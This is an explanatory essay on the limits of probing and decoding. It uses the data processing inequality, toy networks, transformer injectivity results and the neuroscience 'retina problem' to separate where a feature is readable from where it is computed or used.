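# Decodability from early processing stages: the data processing inequality and the retina problem in probing

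## Probes, stages and the claim being judged

A probe is a small statistical model that researchers train to predict some feature of an input, such as a word's part of speech or the object in a picture, from activity inside a neural network or a brain. Neuroscientists used the method first and still call it decoding. Several groups brought it to artificial networks around 2016, as Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021) recount in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*. Researchers use probes because nobody can read thousands of raw numbers by eye, and a probe turns them into a score on a question that people can understand. Most disputes about probing are over which conclusions that score supports.

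In *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, Leung (2026) gave Gemma 3 1B, a small language model with 26 layers, prompts in which a negation may reverse an adjective. "Wonderful" and "not terrible" count as positive, and "not wonderful" counts as negative. A probe on the activity at layer 10 sorted all 64 test prompts correctly, but so did the probe at layer 8, and the one at layer 5 was already right 88% of the time. The layer 10 result therefore doesn't show that layer 10 works out what the negation does to the adjective. Leung doesn't accept that layer 8 does this either, because the score shows where this kind of probe can first read the feature, but not which parts of the network assembled it.

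A more general obstacle is the data processing inequality, a theorem that no stage in a processing chain holds more information about the input than the stages before it. So whatever a probe finds at layer 10 could in principle be found at every earlier layer and in the text itself.

### Layers, tokens and the residual stream

A neural network sends its input through a sequence of layers. Each layer transforms the numbers it receives by a rule fixed during training and passes on the result. The vector of numbers that a layer produces for a given input is its activation, which often has thousands of entries.

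Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a starting vector, its embedding. From there on the network keeps one running vector at each token position, and every layer adds something to it:

x(next) = x + f(x)

Here x is the running vector and f is the layer's computation. One part of that computation, attention, moves information between token positions, so the vector for "wonderful" can reflect the "not" before it. The other part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream and define it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. What a layer adds to the stream stays there until another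 layer deletes it.

A probe on the residual stream after layer 10 reads a sum of eleven terms, one from the embedding and one from each of ten layers, and any of them may have introduced the feature. One response is to probe the parts separately, as *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) does by fitting separate probes in every layer to the attention output, the MLP output and the stream after both. This narrows down the feature's source a little, though a layer can also copy into its output information that was already in the stream.

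Brains also process information in stages, and the best-studied example is the visual pathway. Signals travel from the retina through a relay in the thalamus to the primary visual cortex (V1), then through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex. According to *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, responses there are selective for what an object is and tolerant of changes in its position, size, pose and background. DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012), in *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, describe rapid object recognition as a largely feedforward cascade along this pathway, which makes the pathway roughly comparable to a stack of layers.

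### How researchers train and score a probe

A probing study uses a set of stimuli, the system's activity in response to each, and a label for each that comes from outside the system. Ivanova and colleagues define a probe as a supervised model trained to find the best mapping between activity and labels, within some limit on the mapping's form. Usually the mapping must be linear.

Leung's procedure is typical. He ran 192 labelled training prompts through Gemma and averaged the residual stream over token positions, which gave one vector x per prompt at each of 27 readout points (the embedding and 26 layers). At each point he fitted a logistic regression as the probe. It computes a weighted sum of the entries of x plus a constant, w·x + b, and converts the result into a probability that the prompt is positive. Fitting adjusts only the weights w and the constant b, not the language model. The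 probe's score is the share of 64 held-out prompts that it classified correctly.

Scoring probes on held-out data is essential because each activation has so many entries. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) used 500 examples from Chameleon-7B, a model of text and images, with 4,096 entries per activation. When entries outnumber examples, some set of weights will almost always reproduce any labelling of the training set, even one assigned by coin flips. The paper used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the examples into five parts, trains the probe on four, scores it on the fifth, and repeats until every part has served as the test. Chance level also needs to be measured. *Where meaning lives* (2026), which predicted human ratings of words from activations, shuffled the ratings among the words to measure how well a probe scores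 when the ratings have no real relation to the activations.

None of this detects a shortcut present in both the training and test data. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, probed a robot-control model for task progress, the fraction of the job still to go. A linear probe at layer 0 of the model's language backbone accounted for 95% of the variance. They then swapped the object named in the instruction, so that the instruction named an apple while the robot was filmed moving a pear. The probe's output barely changed, apparently because it relied on the images and not the instruction. A probe retrained at layer 10, with swapped instructions included and labelled as no progress, did respond to the change, but it accounted for 33% of the variance on ordinary data. The rough labels account for some of that drop. A similar problem applies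 to grammar. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) points out that a probe for grammatical category may succeed because the activations encode which word it is, and the word mostly determines the category.

### Measuring information in bits

Accuracy depends on the probe as much as on the stage. To describe the stage alone, researchers use three quantities from information theory. T denotes the label and R denotes the activity at the stage.

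The entropy of the label, H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t), is the average uncertainty about it before anyone looks at the stage. For a label that is positive half the time it is 1 bit. The conditional entropy H(T|R) is the average uncertainty left over for someone who knows the activity and can make perfect use of it. Mutual information is the difference:

I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R)

Suppose a stage consists of a single unit that is either on or off. It is on for 90% of positive prompts and 10% of negative ones, and the two kinds are equally common. When the unit is on, the prompt is positive with probability 0.9, which leaves an uncertainty of −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.469 bits about the label. The uncertainty is the same when the unit is off, so the unit carries 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits about the label.

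In a real network nobody knows these probabilities. What a researcher has is a probe, which supplies its own guess q(t|r) at the probability of each label given the activity. Its cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ q over the correct labels, so a probe pays heavily for being confident and wrong. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, split this cost in two:

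cross-entropy = H(T|R) + average KL(p‖q)

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities q lie from the true ones p. It is zero when they agree and can never be negative. So the cross-entropy is at least as large as the conditional entropy, and subtracting it from the label entropy can only give too small an answer:

I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − cross-entropy

Suppose a probe on the single unit always favors the more likely label but assigns it a probability of only 0.7. Its cross-entropy is −0.9 log₂ 0.7 − 0.1 log₂ 0.3 ≈ 0.637 bits, so the bound is 0.363 bits, although the unit carries 0.531. The entire 0.168-bit gap comes from the probe's underconfidence.

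A linear probe can miss all the information a stage carries about the label. Suppose a stage has two units, one that is on when the adjective is a positive word and one that is on when there is a negation, with all four combinations equally common. Together the units determine the label, so the mutual information is one bit, but no weighted sum of them can separate the classes. Each unit is on in one of the two positive cases ("wonderful", "not terrible") and one of the two negative cases ("terrible", "not wonderful"). The two pairs therefore have the same total score whatever the weights, so the positives cannot both lie above a threshold while the negatives both lie below it. The logistic regression with the lowest cross-entropy predicts 50% for every input, which gives a cross-entropy of 1 bit and a lower bound of zero on the mutual information. This probably happened at Gemma's embedding,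 where Leung's probe scored exactly 50% although the prompt contains everything a reader needs to work out the label.

So a good probe score establishes that information is present, but we can conclude very little from a bad one. The score has to be measured on fresh data, because a probe that has memorized its training labels has a cross-entropy near zero on them, and the formula would then give a full bit of information even for pure noise. The estimate can also be too high by chance if the test set is small.

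Mutual information also does not depend on how hard the information is to extract. A separate measure, usable information, counts only what a specified class of probes can extract.

### Four claims

"Layer 10 represents negation" could mean at least four things, and the evidence each one needs is different.

1. The feature is present at the stage: its activity has some mutual information with the feature. Any probe at all, however powerful, shows this by beating chance on held-out data.
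2. The feature is linearly readable there, or "explicit" in the vocabulary of neuroscience. To show it, the probe that beats chance must be a weighted sum.
3. The stage computes the feature, meaning that its own operation makes the feature available in a form that its input did not have. Showing this takes a comparison with what the same kind of probe gets from the stage's input, and then an intervention on the operation itself to confirm that it produces the difference.
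4. Later stages use the feature. Someone has to change it in the activity and see the system's output change in the way that use would predict.

The second claim implies the first, but there are few other implications among the four claims. For Gemma at layer 10, Leung's result supports the first two claims. The scores at layers 5 to 8 count against the third, at least for the linear form of the feature, and the fourth is untested.

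Damaging a feature at some layer can damage behavior even if the feature doesn't come from that layer, though people tend to treat the third and fourth claims as the same. In an example from Ivanova and colleagues, removing part-of-speech information from an early layer will make the network do worse even if it only works out parts of speech several layers later, because the later layers no longer have the information they need to do so.

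A probe's success also doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe reads. In Chameleon-7B, a probe on the whole activation succeeded at every layer, but interventions had their largest effect at layer 5, so the probe's score didn't indicate where the effect was. Bhardwaj and colleagues shifted the robot model's layer-0 activity by an amount that should have advanced the progress reading by a fifth of the task. The readings at later layers did not change, and the robot's actions came no closer to those of the later moment. The model may still track progress along another direction, but the experiment gave no sign that it uses the one the probe found. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) recommend using probing only to generate hypotheses about which components matter, and confirming those hypotheses with interventions or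 other methods.

Researchers have not always kept these claims separate. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) probed BERT, an early transformer from Google, for a series of linguistic features. They wrote in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* that the "regions responsible for each step" appear in the order in which a traditional language-processing system would run the steps, with parts of speech first and coreference last. The word "responsible" implies the third claim, but they measured how well a probe does as it gains access to more layers and which layers it weights most, which is evidence of the second kind or close to it. 89% of part-of-speech tags were already correct at layer 0, before BERT had used any context. They did exclude such cases when they estimated the typical layer for each feature, and they warned that observing a pattern "does not tell us how it is used".

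In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 papers on what transformers learn about syntax, and found that researchers still use probes mainly to locate the layers where syntactic information is most accessible. Of 147 studies with probes, 85% reported success. The success rate hardly varied across grammatical phenomena, although the models' performance on them varies a good deal. Such a uniform rate would be surprising if probes measured what a model can do with the information. Only 19% of the studies used interventions.

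## Why a feature readable late is also readable early

Leung's probe classified every test prompt correctly at layer 10 of Gemma, while the same kind of probe on the embedding did no better than chance. The data processing inequality, which Ivanova and colleagues credit to Claude Shannon's 1948 work on information theory, guarantees that another probe can classify all of those prompts correctly from the embedding, and one of its proofs shows how to build that probe.

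### The inequality and the chain rule

Let T be the label, X the input, and R₁, R₂ and so on the activity at successive layers. The theorem applies when they form a Markov chain:

T → X → R₁ → R₂ → …

The arrows don't have to represent causes. They mean that each item depends on the ones before it only through its immediate predecessor. A plain stack of layers meets this condition, because layer 2 receives nothing except R₁ and the network never receives the label. A layer may also add random noise, as long as the noise has no connection to anything earlier in the chain. For any such chain,

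I(T;X) ≥ I(T;R₁) ≥ I(T;R₂) ≥ …

so information about the label can stay level or fall from one layer to the next, but it can't rise. Xie, in *Lecture 4*, of a university course on information theory, puts this as "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference" and derives it from the chain rule for mutual information.

That derivation needs one more quantity, the conditional mutual information:

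I(T;R₂|R₁) = H(T|R₁) − H(T|R₁,R₂)

This is the number of extra bits about the label that R₂ gives to somebody who already knows R₁. It is never negative, since learning something more can't increase a person's average uncertainty if they use it perfectly. Now suppose somebody learns both R₁ and R₂. The total they find out about the label doesn't depend on which they learn first, and the chain rule expresses this as an equation:

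I(T;R₁) + I(T;R₂|R₁) = I(T;R₂) + I(T;R₁|R₂)

Layer 2 works from R₁ alone, so R₂ has nothing to add for somebody who knows R₁, and I(T;R₂|R₁) is zero. That leaves

I(T;R₁) = I(T;R₂) + I(T;R₁|R₂) ≥ I(T;R₂)

The same step applies to every pair of neighbors in the chain. The leftover term I(T;R₁|R₂) is the information about the label that layer 2 loses.

### Turning a late probe into an early one

The other proof is more concrete. Suppose a probe g works at layer 10, and let f be everything the network does between layer 5 and layer 10. Applying f and then g to the layer 5 activity r gives a label, g(f(r)), so the combination is a probe on layer 5. It carries out the same calculation as running the network to layer 10 and applying g there, so it gives the same answer on every prompt and has the same accuracy.

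In Gemma, the logistic regression from layer 10 is right on every test prompt. Attaching layers 6 to 10 in front of it would make a probe that reads layer 5 and is also right on every prompt, whereas Leung's own layer 5 probe was right on 88%. Attaching layers 1 to 10 would make an equally accurate probe that reads the embedding. Both probes would need a separate vector for each token rather than the average over tokens that Leung's probes used, because attention works across tokens. The second probe's accuracy would not show that the embedding works out negation, and neuroscientists give the same warning about "decoding from the retina".

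The construction also proves the inequality for information measured in bits. Suppose g returns the true probability of each label given the activity at layer 10, so its cross-entropy is exactly H(T|R₁₀). Combining g with the layers in between gives a probe on layer 5 with the same cross-entropy. No probe on layer 5 can have a cross-entropy below H(T|R₅), so H(T|R₅) is at most H(T|R₁₀), and layer 5 holds at least as much information about the label as layer 10. If the layers in between are noisy, the early probe can run them many times and average the probabilities g returns, which gives a cross-entropy at least as low.

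The best possible error rate therefore never falls with depth. The Bayes classifier achieves this rate by always picking the most probable label given the activity, and some probe at an earlier layer can match its accuracy at a later one. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove this directly for two classes. *Steps Towards a Theory of Visual Information* (2011) gives a version for Bayes risk, the average cost of a classifier's decisions, and concludes that "there is no benefit in pre-processing the data".

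The error rate can rise when a layer merges activations whose best guesses differ. Suppose two activations are equally common, and the label is positive with probability 0.9 given the first and 0.3 given the second. A classifier that can distinguish them predicts "positive" for the first and "negative" for the second, and is wrong 20% of the time. If the next layer maps both to the same output, the label is positive with probability 0.6 given that output, and the best guess is wrong 40% of the time.

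Merging can also lose information without changing the error rate. If the label is positive with probability 0.9 for one activation and 0.7 for the other, the best guess is "positive" for both, and it is wrong 20% of the time before and after merging. But the average uncertainty about the label rises from 0.675 to 0.722 bits, because the merged activation no longer distinguishes the safer guesses from the riskier ones.

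### A toy network

We can calculate everything for a network with only two input bits, a and b. The bits are independent, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The label is a XOR b, which is 1 when exactly one of the bits is 1. This is the negation problem again, with a marking a positive adjective and b marking a "not".

Layer 0 is the input, (a, b). Layer 1 has two units, a+b and max(0, a+b−1). The second is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common component of neural networks that replaces negative values with zero. Slides from Georgetown University use a network with two ReLU units to show how adding a layer makes it possible to compute XOR.

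The input (0, 0) gives (0, 0) at layer 1. Both (0, 1) and (1, 0) give (1, 0), and (1, 1) gives (2, 1). Subtracting twice the second number from the first gives 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the four inputs, which are their labels. Layer 2 does this subtraction and keeps only the result. Layer 3 copies that result but randomly flips it 10% of the time.

| Layer | Activity | Bits about the label | Bits about a | Bits about the whole input | Lowest possible error on the label |
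|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (a, b) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0% |
| 1 | (a+b, max(0, a+b−1)) | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0% |
| 2 | a XOR b | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 3 | a XOR b, flipped 10% of the time | 0.53 | 0 | 0.53 | 10% |

In each information column, the values never increase from one layer to the next. At layer 1, a quarter of inputs give a sum of 0, so a must be 0, and another quarter give a sum of 2, so a must be 1. The remaining half give a sum of 1, which leaves a equally likely to be 0 or 1. On average, layer 1 therefore carries half a bit of information about a and leaves half a bit of uncertainty. Layer 2 carries no information about a, because a label of 1 is equally likely to come from (1, 0) or (0, 1), and a label of 0 from (0, 0) or (1, 1). No probe on layer 2 can predict a better than chance, however powerful it is or however much data it has.

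Layer 3 has 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits about the label, as in the earlier example of a unit that is right 90% of the time. By the chain rule, layer 2's full bit about the label equals the 0.531 bits that layer 3 keeps plus the 0.469 bits that the flips destroy. Fano's inequality, which Xie's notes also cover, gives the minimum error rate for a given remaining uncertainty about the label, H(T|R). For a label with two equally common values, an error rate of e is possible only if −e log₂ e − (1−e) log₂(1−e) is at least H(T|R). Here H(T|R) is 0.469 bits, so e can't be lower than 10%.

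The best probe on layer 2 reads the number directly. Attached to layer 1, it becomes the first number minus twice the second, and attached to layer 0, it becomes (a+b) − 2·max(0, a+b−1). All three are always right. Starting from layer 3, the construction gives a probe on layer 2 that flips the value 10% of the time before reading it. This probe is right 90% of the time, while reading layer 2 directly is always right. So the best early probe is at least as accurate as the late probe, and may be more accurate.

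### When a layer loses nothing

Equality holds when I(T;R₁|R₂) is zero, meaning that R₁ adds no information about the label once R₂ is known. This is always the case if the layer is one-to-one, meaning that it never gives two different inputs the same output. An inverse can then recover R₁ from R₂. Applying the inverse is also a processing step, so the inequality holds in the other direction too, and R₁ and R₂ carry equal information about every possible label.

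A layer can keep all the information about one label without being one-to-one. Layer 1 of the toy network merges (0, 1) with (1, 0) and loses half a bit about the input, but both inputs have the label 1, so it loses nothing about the label. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. In Xie's example, somebody tosses a bent coin many times to estimate how often it lands heads. The number of heads contains everything the tosses reveal about the coin, even though it leaves out their order.

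For language models, the question is whether two different texts can produce the same activations. Many parts of a transformer can map different vectors to the same output. Normalization, for example, rescales a vector to a standard size, so a vector and its double come out almost the same. But a language model only receives sequences of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and these occupy isolated points in a very large space. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) describes language models as invertible on these sequences, although none is invertible on arbitrary inputs.

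Pimentel and colleagues used this idea to prove a theorem about BERT. They assumed that BERT never produces the same vector for two different sentences, or for two positions in one sentence. They argued that the assumption is mild, because there are only countably many sentences and uncountably many possible vectors, so an exact coincidence would be extraordinarily unlikely. (They ignored the fact that computers round numbers.) Under the assumption BERT has an inverse, and with S for the sentence the proof is short:

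I(T;S) ≥ I(T;BERT(S)) ≥ I(T;BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T;S)

Each inequality follows from applying the data processing inequality, first to BERT and then to its inverse. The first and last terms are the same quantity, so every term between them must equal it. BERT's activations therefore contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does, whatever BERT has learned.

This is awkward for the view that probing measures information. Suppose a researcher with perfect probes finds that BERT's vector for a word contains more information about its part of speech than the word alone does. The difference is the information that the rest of the sentence provides about the part of speech, which is a property of the language. Any other network with unique vectors would give the same number, including an untrained one.

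The counting argument makes uniqueness plausible but doesn't prove it, since a network whose weights are all zero gives every sentence the same vector. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* ("injective" means one-to-one), Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved uniqueness for decoder-only transformers such as GPT and Llama, in which each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. Their theorem doesn't cover BERT, which also uses the words that follow.

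Their proof takes two different prompts and considers the squared distance between the vectors that the model gives for their last tokens. This distance is a real-analytic function of the model's weights, a very smooth kind of function that is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of zero volume. To rule out the first case, they need only one setting of the weights that gives the prompts different vectors. If the last tokens differ, weights that pass the last token's embedding straight through do this. If the prompts differ only earlier, one attention head can copy the differing token to the last position. So the weights that give both prompts the same vector have zero volume, and a model with random starting weights has them with probability zero. There are finitely many prompts up to any maximum length, so the same is true for all pairs at once.

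Training changes the weights and could in principle make two prompts collide. Nikolaou and colleagues showed that a step of gradient descent, the standard training method, can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but can't flatten it to zero volume. The prompts therefore stay distinct with probability one after any finite number of steps. The theorem assumes smooth components, which excludes ReLU, and step sizes between 0 and 1. It also doesn't cover weights set by hand, for example to give two tokens the same embedding.

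The theorem is about exact real numbers, so whether collisions occur on actual computers has to be tested. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and counted two vectors as colliding only if they were less than 0.000001 apart. They found no collisions at any layer they tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.62 apart at the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors and added every possible next token to each, which gave over 343 billion pairs per model, again with no collisions. One of the two models in this test was Gemma 3 1B, the model that Leung probed. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) also found no exact collisions in LLaMA-3 or Qwen models, even after rounding the activations to 8 bits.

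If the prompt determines the label, as it does in the negation task, every layer of a one-to-one model holds all the information about the label. The climb from 50% to 100% in Leung's scores must therefore come from a change in how well that kind of probe can extract the information, rather than an increase in the information itself.

### Recovering the input in practice

An inverse may exist but still be hard to compute. Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the prompt one token at a time. It needs the vectors at every position of some layer, although by the theorem the last position's vector alone identifies the prompt. The first vector depends only on the first token, so SIPIT tries tokens until the model reproduces that vector, then keeps the token and moves to the next position. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's activations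 in about 28 seconds per prompt. Trying tokens in random order also worked, but took over an hour.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tried a different search on GPT-2's last layer. For each position, they adjusted an artificial embedding until the model's output was close to the target, then tested only the real tokens nearest to it. They recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly with 1,000 adjustment steps and up to 2,000 candidate tokens, and 97.5% with 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates. SIPIT recovered all 100 prompts they ran it on for comparison, so the failures came from the search, not from information missing in the activations. Someone who saw only the 66.9% might have concluded that GPT-2 discards part of its input.

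Image networks appear to discard a lot of information. In *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) studied nine convolutional networks, whose layers apply the same small filters to every patch of an image. For each layer, they trained a linear decoder to reconstruct patches of the layer's own input from its output at the same location. They scored the decoder by the share of the patches' variance it recovered on new images. In seven of the nine networks, the score fell from about 1.0 at the first layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 at the last, counting only layers whose filters cover more than one position.

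Part of the loss comes from the network's design, since a ReLU maps every negative number to zero and some layers reduce a patch of 1,152 numbers to 128. But these scores are not mutual information. Larger decoders recovered more from the layers that compress their input, so the linear score is only a lower bound on what a decoder could recover. Neighboring patches also overlap, so a layer's full output may determine a patch even if the output at one location doesn't. A layer that discards most of its input may still keep all the information about the object in the picture, as layer 1 of the toy network does for XOR.

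Estimating mutual information directly doesn't reliably solve this problem. Spiridonov and colleagues report that when Wickstrøm and colleagues did this for VGG16, an image network in which each layer receives only the previous layer's output, the estimates obeyed the data processing inequality at all layers but one. Such a network can't violate the inequality, so the exception must be an error in the estimate.

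### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem guarantees that a good early probe exists, but little else about it. Its weights may differ from the late probe's. In the toy network, the late probe's weights can't be reused because they take one number as input and layer 1 has two. All layers of a transformer have vectors of the same length, so a researcher can apply layer 10's weights to layer 5, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the result will beat chance. This is why probing studies usually train a new probe for each layer.

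The early probe may also have to be much more complicated. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained a linear probe after each block of ResNet-50, an image network, to predict a picture's ImageNet category. The probe's error rate was 99% on the raw pixels, 94% after the first block and 31% after the last. They noted that this only appears to contradict the inequality, which limits the best probe of any kind but allows the best linear probe to improve with depth. They illustrated this with a photograph of a lion and a printout of the image file as code. The printout contains at least as much information, but a person could recognize the lion in time to react only from the photograph.

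An early probe never needs to be more complex than the layers in between followed by the late probe. For Gemma's embedding, that upper bound is ten transformer layers plus a logistic regression. A much smaller probe might work for simple phrases, since the toy network solves the same logical problem with two hidden units. The theorem doesn't establish how much simpler than the upper bound an adequate probe can be.

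The existence of an early probe doesn't mean that anyone could find it by training. The attached probe reuses layers that the network learned from far more text than a probing study has. Leung had 192 labelled prompts, which is far too few to learn the equivalent of ten transformer layers.

Turgeman and Tirer worked out how much a limited training set matters in a simple case. The data are points with d coordinates in two equally common classes, each a cloud of normally distributed noise around its own center. Their classifier estimates the two centers from N training examples per class and assigns each new point to the nearer one. With S for the squared distance between the centers relative to the noise, its error rate is approximately

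Q( √S / √(1 + (1 + d/2S)/N + d/(4SN²)) )

where Q(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. With unlimited data this becomes Q(√S), the error of the best possible classifier. With limited data, every additional coordinate adds noise to the estimated centers.

They then considered a processing step that cuts the d coordinates to k while fully preserving the difference between the centers. This step can't add information, but it lowers the approximate error for every finite N because k replaces d in the formula. For S = 2.25 and 100 examples per class, cutting 2,000 coordinates to 1,000 lowers the error from about 26% to 20%. The best possible error is about 7% with or without the cut. Turgeman and Tirer show that unlabelled data are enough to learn this step. A network's early layers could help a probe in the same way, by removing variation unrelated to the label. The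 probe's score would then rise with depth even though the amount of information about the label did not increase.

Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of its sentence. If BERT's vectors are unique, each one identifies its word, so BERT must hold at least as much information about parts of speech as fastText does. They used large nonlinear probes and kept the best of 50 for each estimate, but the estimate was higher for BERT in only five of eleven languages. In Turkish, the probe on BERT left 0.36 bits of uncertainty and the one on fastText left 0.23. They attributed this to the difficulty of learning the right mapping from a finite training set. But the size of the training set can't be the whole explanation, because BERT did worse than fastText in Turkish with almost 38,000 training words and better in Marathi with fewer than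 3,000.

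## Decoding from the retina: the caution in neuroscience

Everything the brain learns about an object by sight reaches it as spikes, the brief electrical pulses that retinal ganglion cells send down the optic nerve. If a person can tell a cup from a shoe by looking, the spikes must differ between cups and shoes. A powerful enough decoder could therefore name the object from the spikes alone, but nobody concludes from this that the retina recognizes objects.

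Ivanova and colleagues use this example to explain what the data processing inequality means for probing. Even if a decoder can read objects from retinal activity, they write, "it doesn't mean that the retina itself performs object recognition". The same check works on other claims, such as "a decoder can read object category from area V4, so V4 works out object category". If the retina replaces V4 and the decoder has no limit, the first half of the claim is still true but the second is false, so a successful decoder isn't enough to support the conclusion. Neuroscientists have tried to strengthen the argument by limiting the decoder's power, testing it on new objects, comparing the area with earlier ones, and linking the results to behavior.

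Part of a decoder from retina to object already exists. Brackbill and colleagues, in *Reconstruction of natural images from responses of primate retinal ganglion cells*, recorded hundreds of ganglion cells at once in isolated macaque retinas while flashing photographs of landscapes, objects, people and animals. They counted each cell's spikes in the 150 milliseconds after a photograph appeared, and predicted the brightness of every pixel as a weighted sum of the counts. On held-out photographs, the correlation between reconstruction and original averaged 0.76 across 15 recordings, even though the reconstructions used only two of the retina's roughly 20 types of ganglion cell. The reconstructions preserved large shapes but lost fine details. Feeding them to an image-recognition network would give a decoder that names objects from retinal spikes, at least where the blur doesn't hide them, but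 the network would do all the recognizing.

### Limiting the decoder

According to Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, Kamitani and Tong (2005) were the first to warn against nonlinear decoders, in *Decoding the visual and subjective contents of the human brain*. Kamitani and Tong used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen in small cubes of brain called voxels, here 3 millimeters wide. Four people looked at striped gratings in one of eight orientations. A linear decoder on 400 voxels from V1 and V2 predicted the orientation with a typical error of 18 to 31 degrees, depending on the person, compared with about 53 degrees for guessing.

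Kamitani and Tong wanted to conclude that individual voxels respond differently to different orientations. A flexible nonlinear decoder would not have supported this, because it could build its own orientation filters from raw brightness values and identify the orientation even if no voxel was tuned to it. They wrote that its success "may spuriously reflect the feature-tuning properties of the pattern analysis algorithm". This is the same worry as in the retina problem, that researchers will credit the brain with a computation the decoder performed, although Kamitani and Tong don't mention the retina or the data processing inequality.

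They also checked that their linear decoder couldn't extract orientation from the pixels by itself. They had shifted the stripes at random from flash to flash, so the brightness of a single pixel carried no information about orientation. The linear decoder did poorly on the pixels of such gratings for every pair of orientations, however far apart. When they first passed the images through nonlinear filters resembling V1 neurons, it became almost perfect for orientations 90 degrees apart, as it was on the real voxels. So some step between the image and the voxels makes orientation linearly readable. We can't identify the step from this comparison, since the retina and thalamus lie in between, but single-neuron recordings in cats and monkeys had already found orientation-tuned cells in V1.

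A linear decoder's accuracy can also fall along the pathway. When each area was decoded separately, the average error was 31 degrees in V1, 29 in V2, 40 in V3 and 46 in V4. In MT+, which processes motion more than form, decoding was no better than chance.

### New cats and new dogs

A linear decoder can still succeed on the retina if the test is too easy. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, imagine a researcher who shows one picture of a cat and one picture of a dog many times, trains a linear decoder on some of the recordings and tests it on the rest. If the decoder works, the two pictures evoke different activity in the recorded area. But they do that in the retina, V1 and the highest visual areas alike, so the result reveals almost nothing about how the area encodes animals.

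Adding more pictures doesn't solve this if the same ones appear in training and testing. A decoder with one weight per neuron or voxel can memorize many pictures individually. The informative test is to train the decoder on pictures of some cats and dogs and test it on pictures of different ones.

A made-up example shows how much the results of the two tests can differ. A retina has six pixels in a ring, numbered 1 to 6. A "cat" is two neighboring lit pixels, a "dog" is two lit pixels with one dark pixel between them, and each can appear at six positions. A decoder trained only on the cat at pixels 1 and 2 and the dog at pixels 1 and 3 could learn the rule "it's a cat if pixel 2 is lit." That rule classifies both training images correctly, but only six of all twelve images, which is chance.

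Better weights can't fix this, for the same reason as in the two-unit negation example. Each pixel is lit in two of the six cats and two of the six dogs, so with any weights the average weighted sum is the same for cats and dogs. But the twelve images are all different, so the ring contains the full one bit of information about which animal is shown.

Even when a decoder passes the test with new animals, we may not know why it makes errors or which features it relies on. Kriegeskorte and Douglas point out that accuracy is usually above chance but well short of perfect, and the errors could come from noisy measurements or from real overlap between the categories in the brain. A good decoder might rely on the shape of the ears, the shape of the eyes or something else. They suggest training it on natural pictures and then testing it on artificial ones that contain only some of these features.

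### Tangled and explicit information

*Untangling invariant object recognition* (DiCarlo and Cox, 2007) gives the standard account of what changes between the retina and the higher visual areas. About a million ganglion cells carry signals out of each eye. If each cell's firing rate is one coordinate, the response to a single glimpse of a face is one point in a space with about a million dimensions. As the face turns, moves or changes size, the point moves along a curved surface, which DiCarlo and Cox call the object's manifold.

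Two faces have two manifolds. In the retina, DiCarlo and Cox compare these to two sheets of paper crumpled together. The sheets don't cross, so each point belongs to one face and the information about identity is there. But no flat plane has one sheet on each side, and a linear decoder can only draw a flat plane. They call such manifolds tangled, and describe the information in them as "badly formatted" rather than missing or noisy. (They allow for exceptions, such as heavily hidden objects, where two objects can produce the same image and only prior knowledge can help.)

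DiCarlo and Cox illustrated this with computer models of two faces, mildly varying the pose, position, size and lighting. The manifolds were tangled in both the raw pixels and a simulated population of 500 V1 neurons. In 500 simulated neurons from inferior temporal cortex (IT), the end of the pathway, a plane separated the manifolds easily. The researchers set the IT neurons' preferences by hand to imitate real recordings, because nobody then knew how to produce such responses from images. The simulation therefore illustrates a good format but doesn't explain how the brain produces it.

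Two more stages are enough to make the cats and dogs on the ring of pixels easy to tell apart. The first stage has six units, one for each pair of neighboring pixels, and a unit switches on only if both its pixels are lit. Every cat turns on exactly one unit and no dog turns on any, so adding up the six units separates the animals perfectly. But a decoder trained on a single cat would still fail on the other cats, because it would have learned about only one of the units. If the second stage adds up the units and passes on the total, training on one cat and one dog is enough to classify all twelve images.

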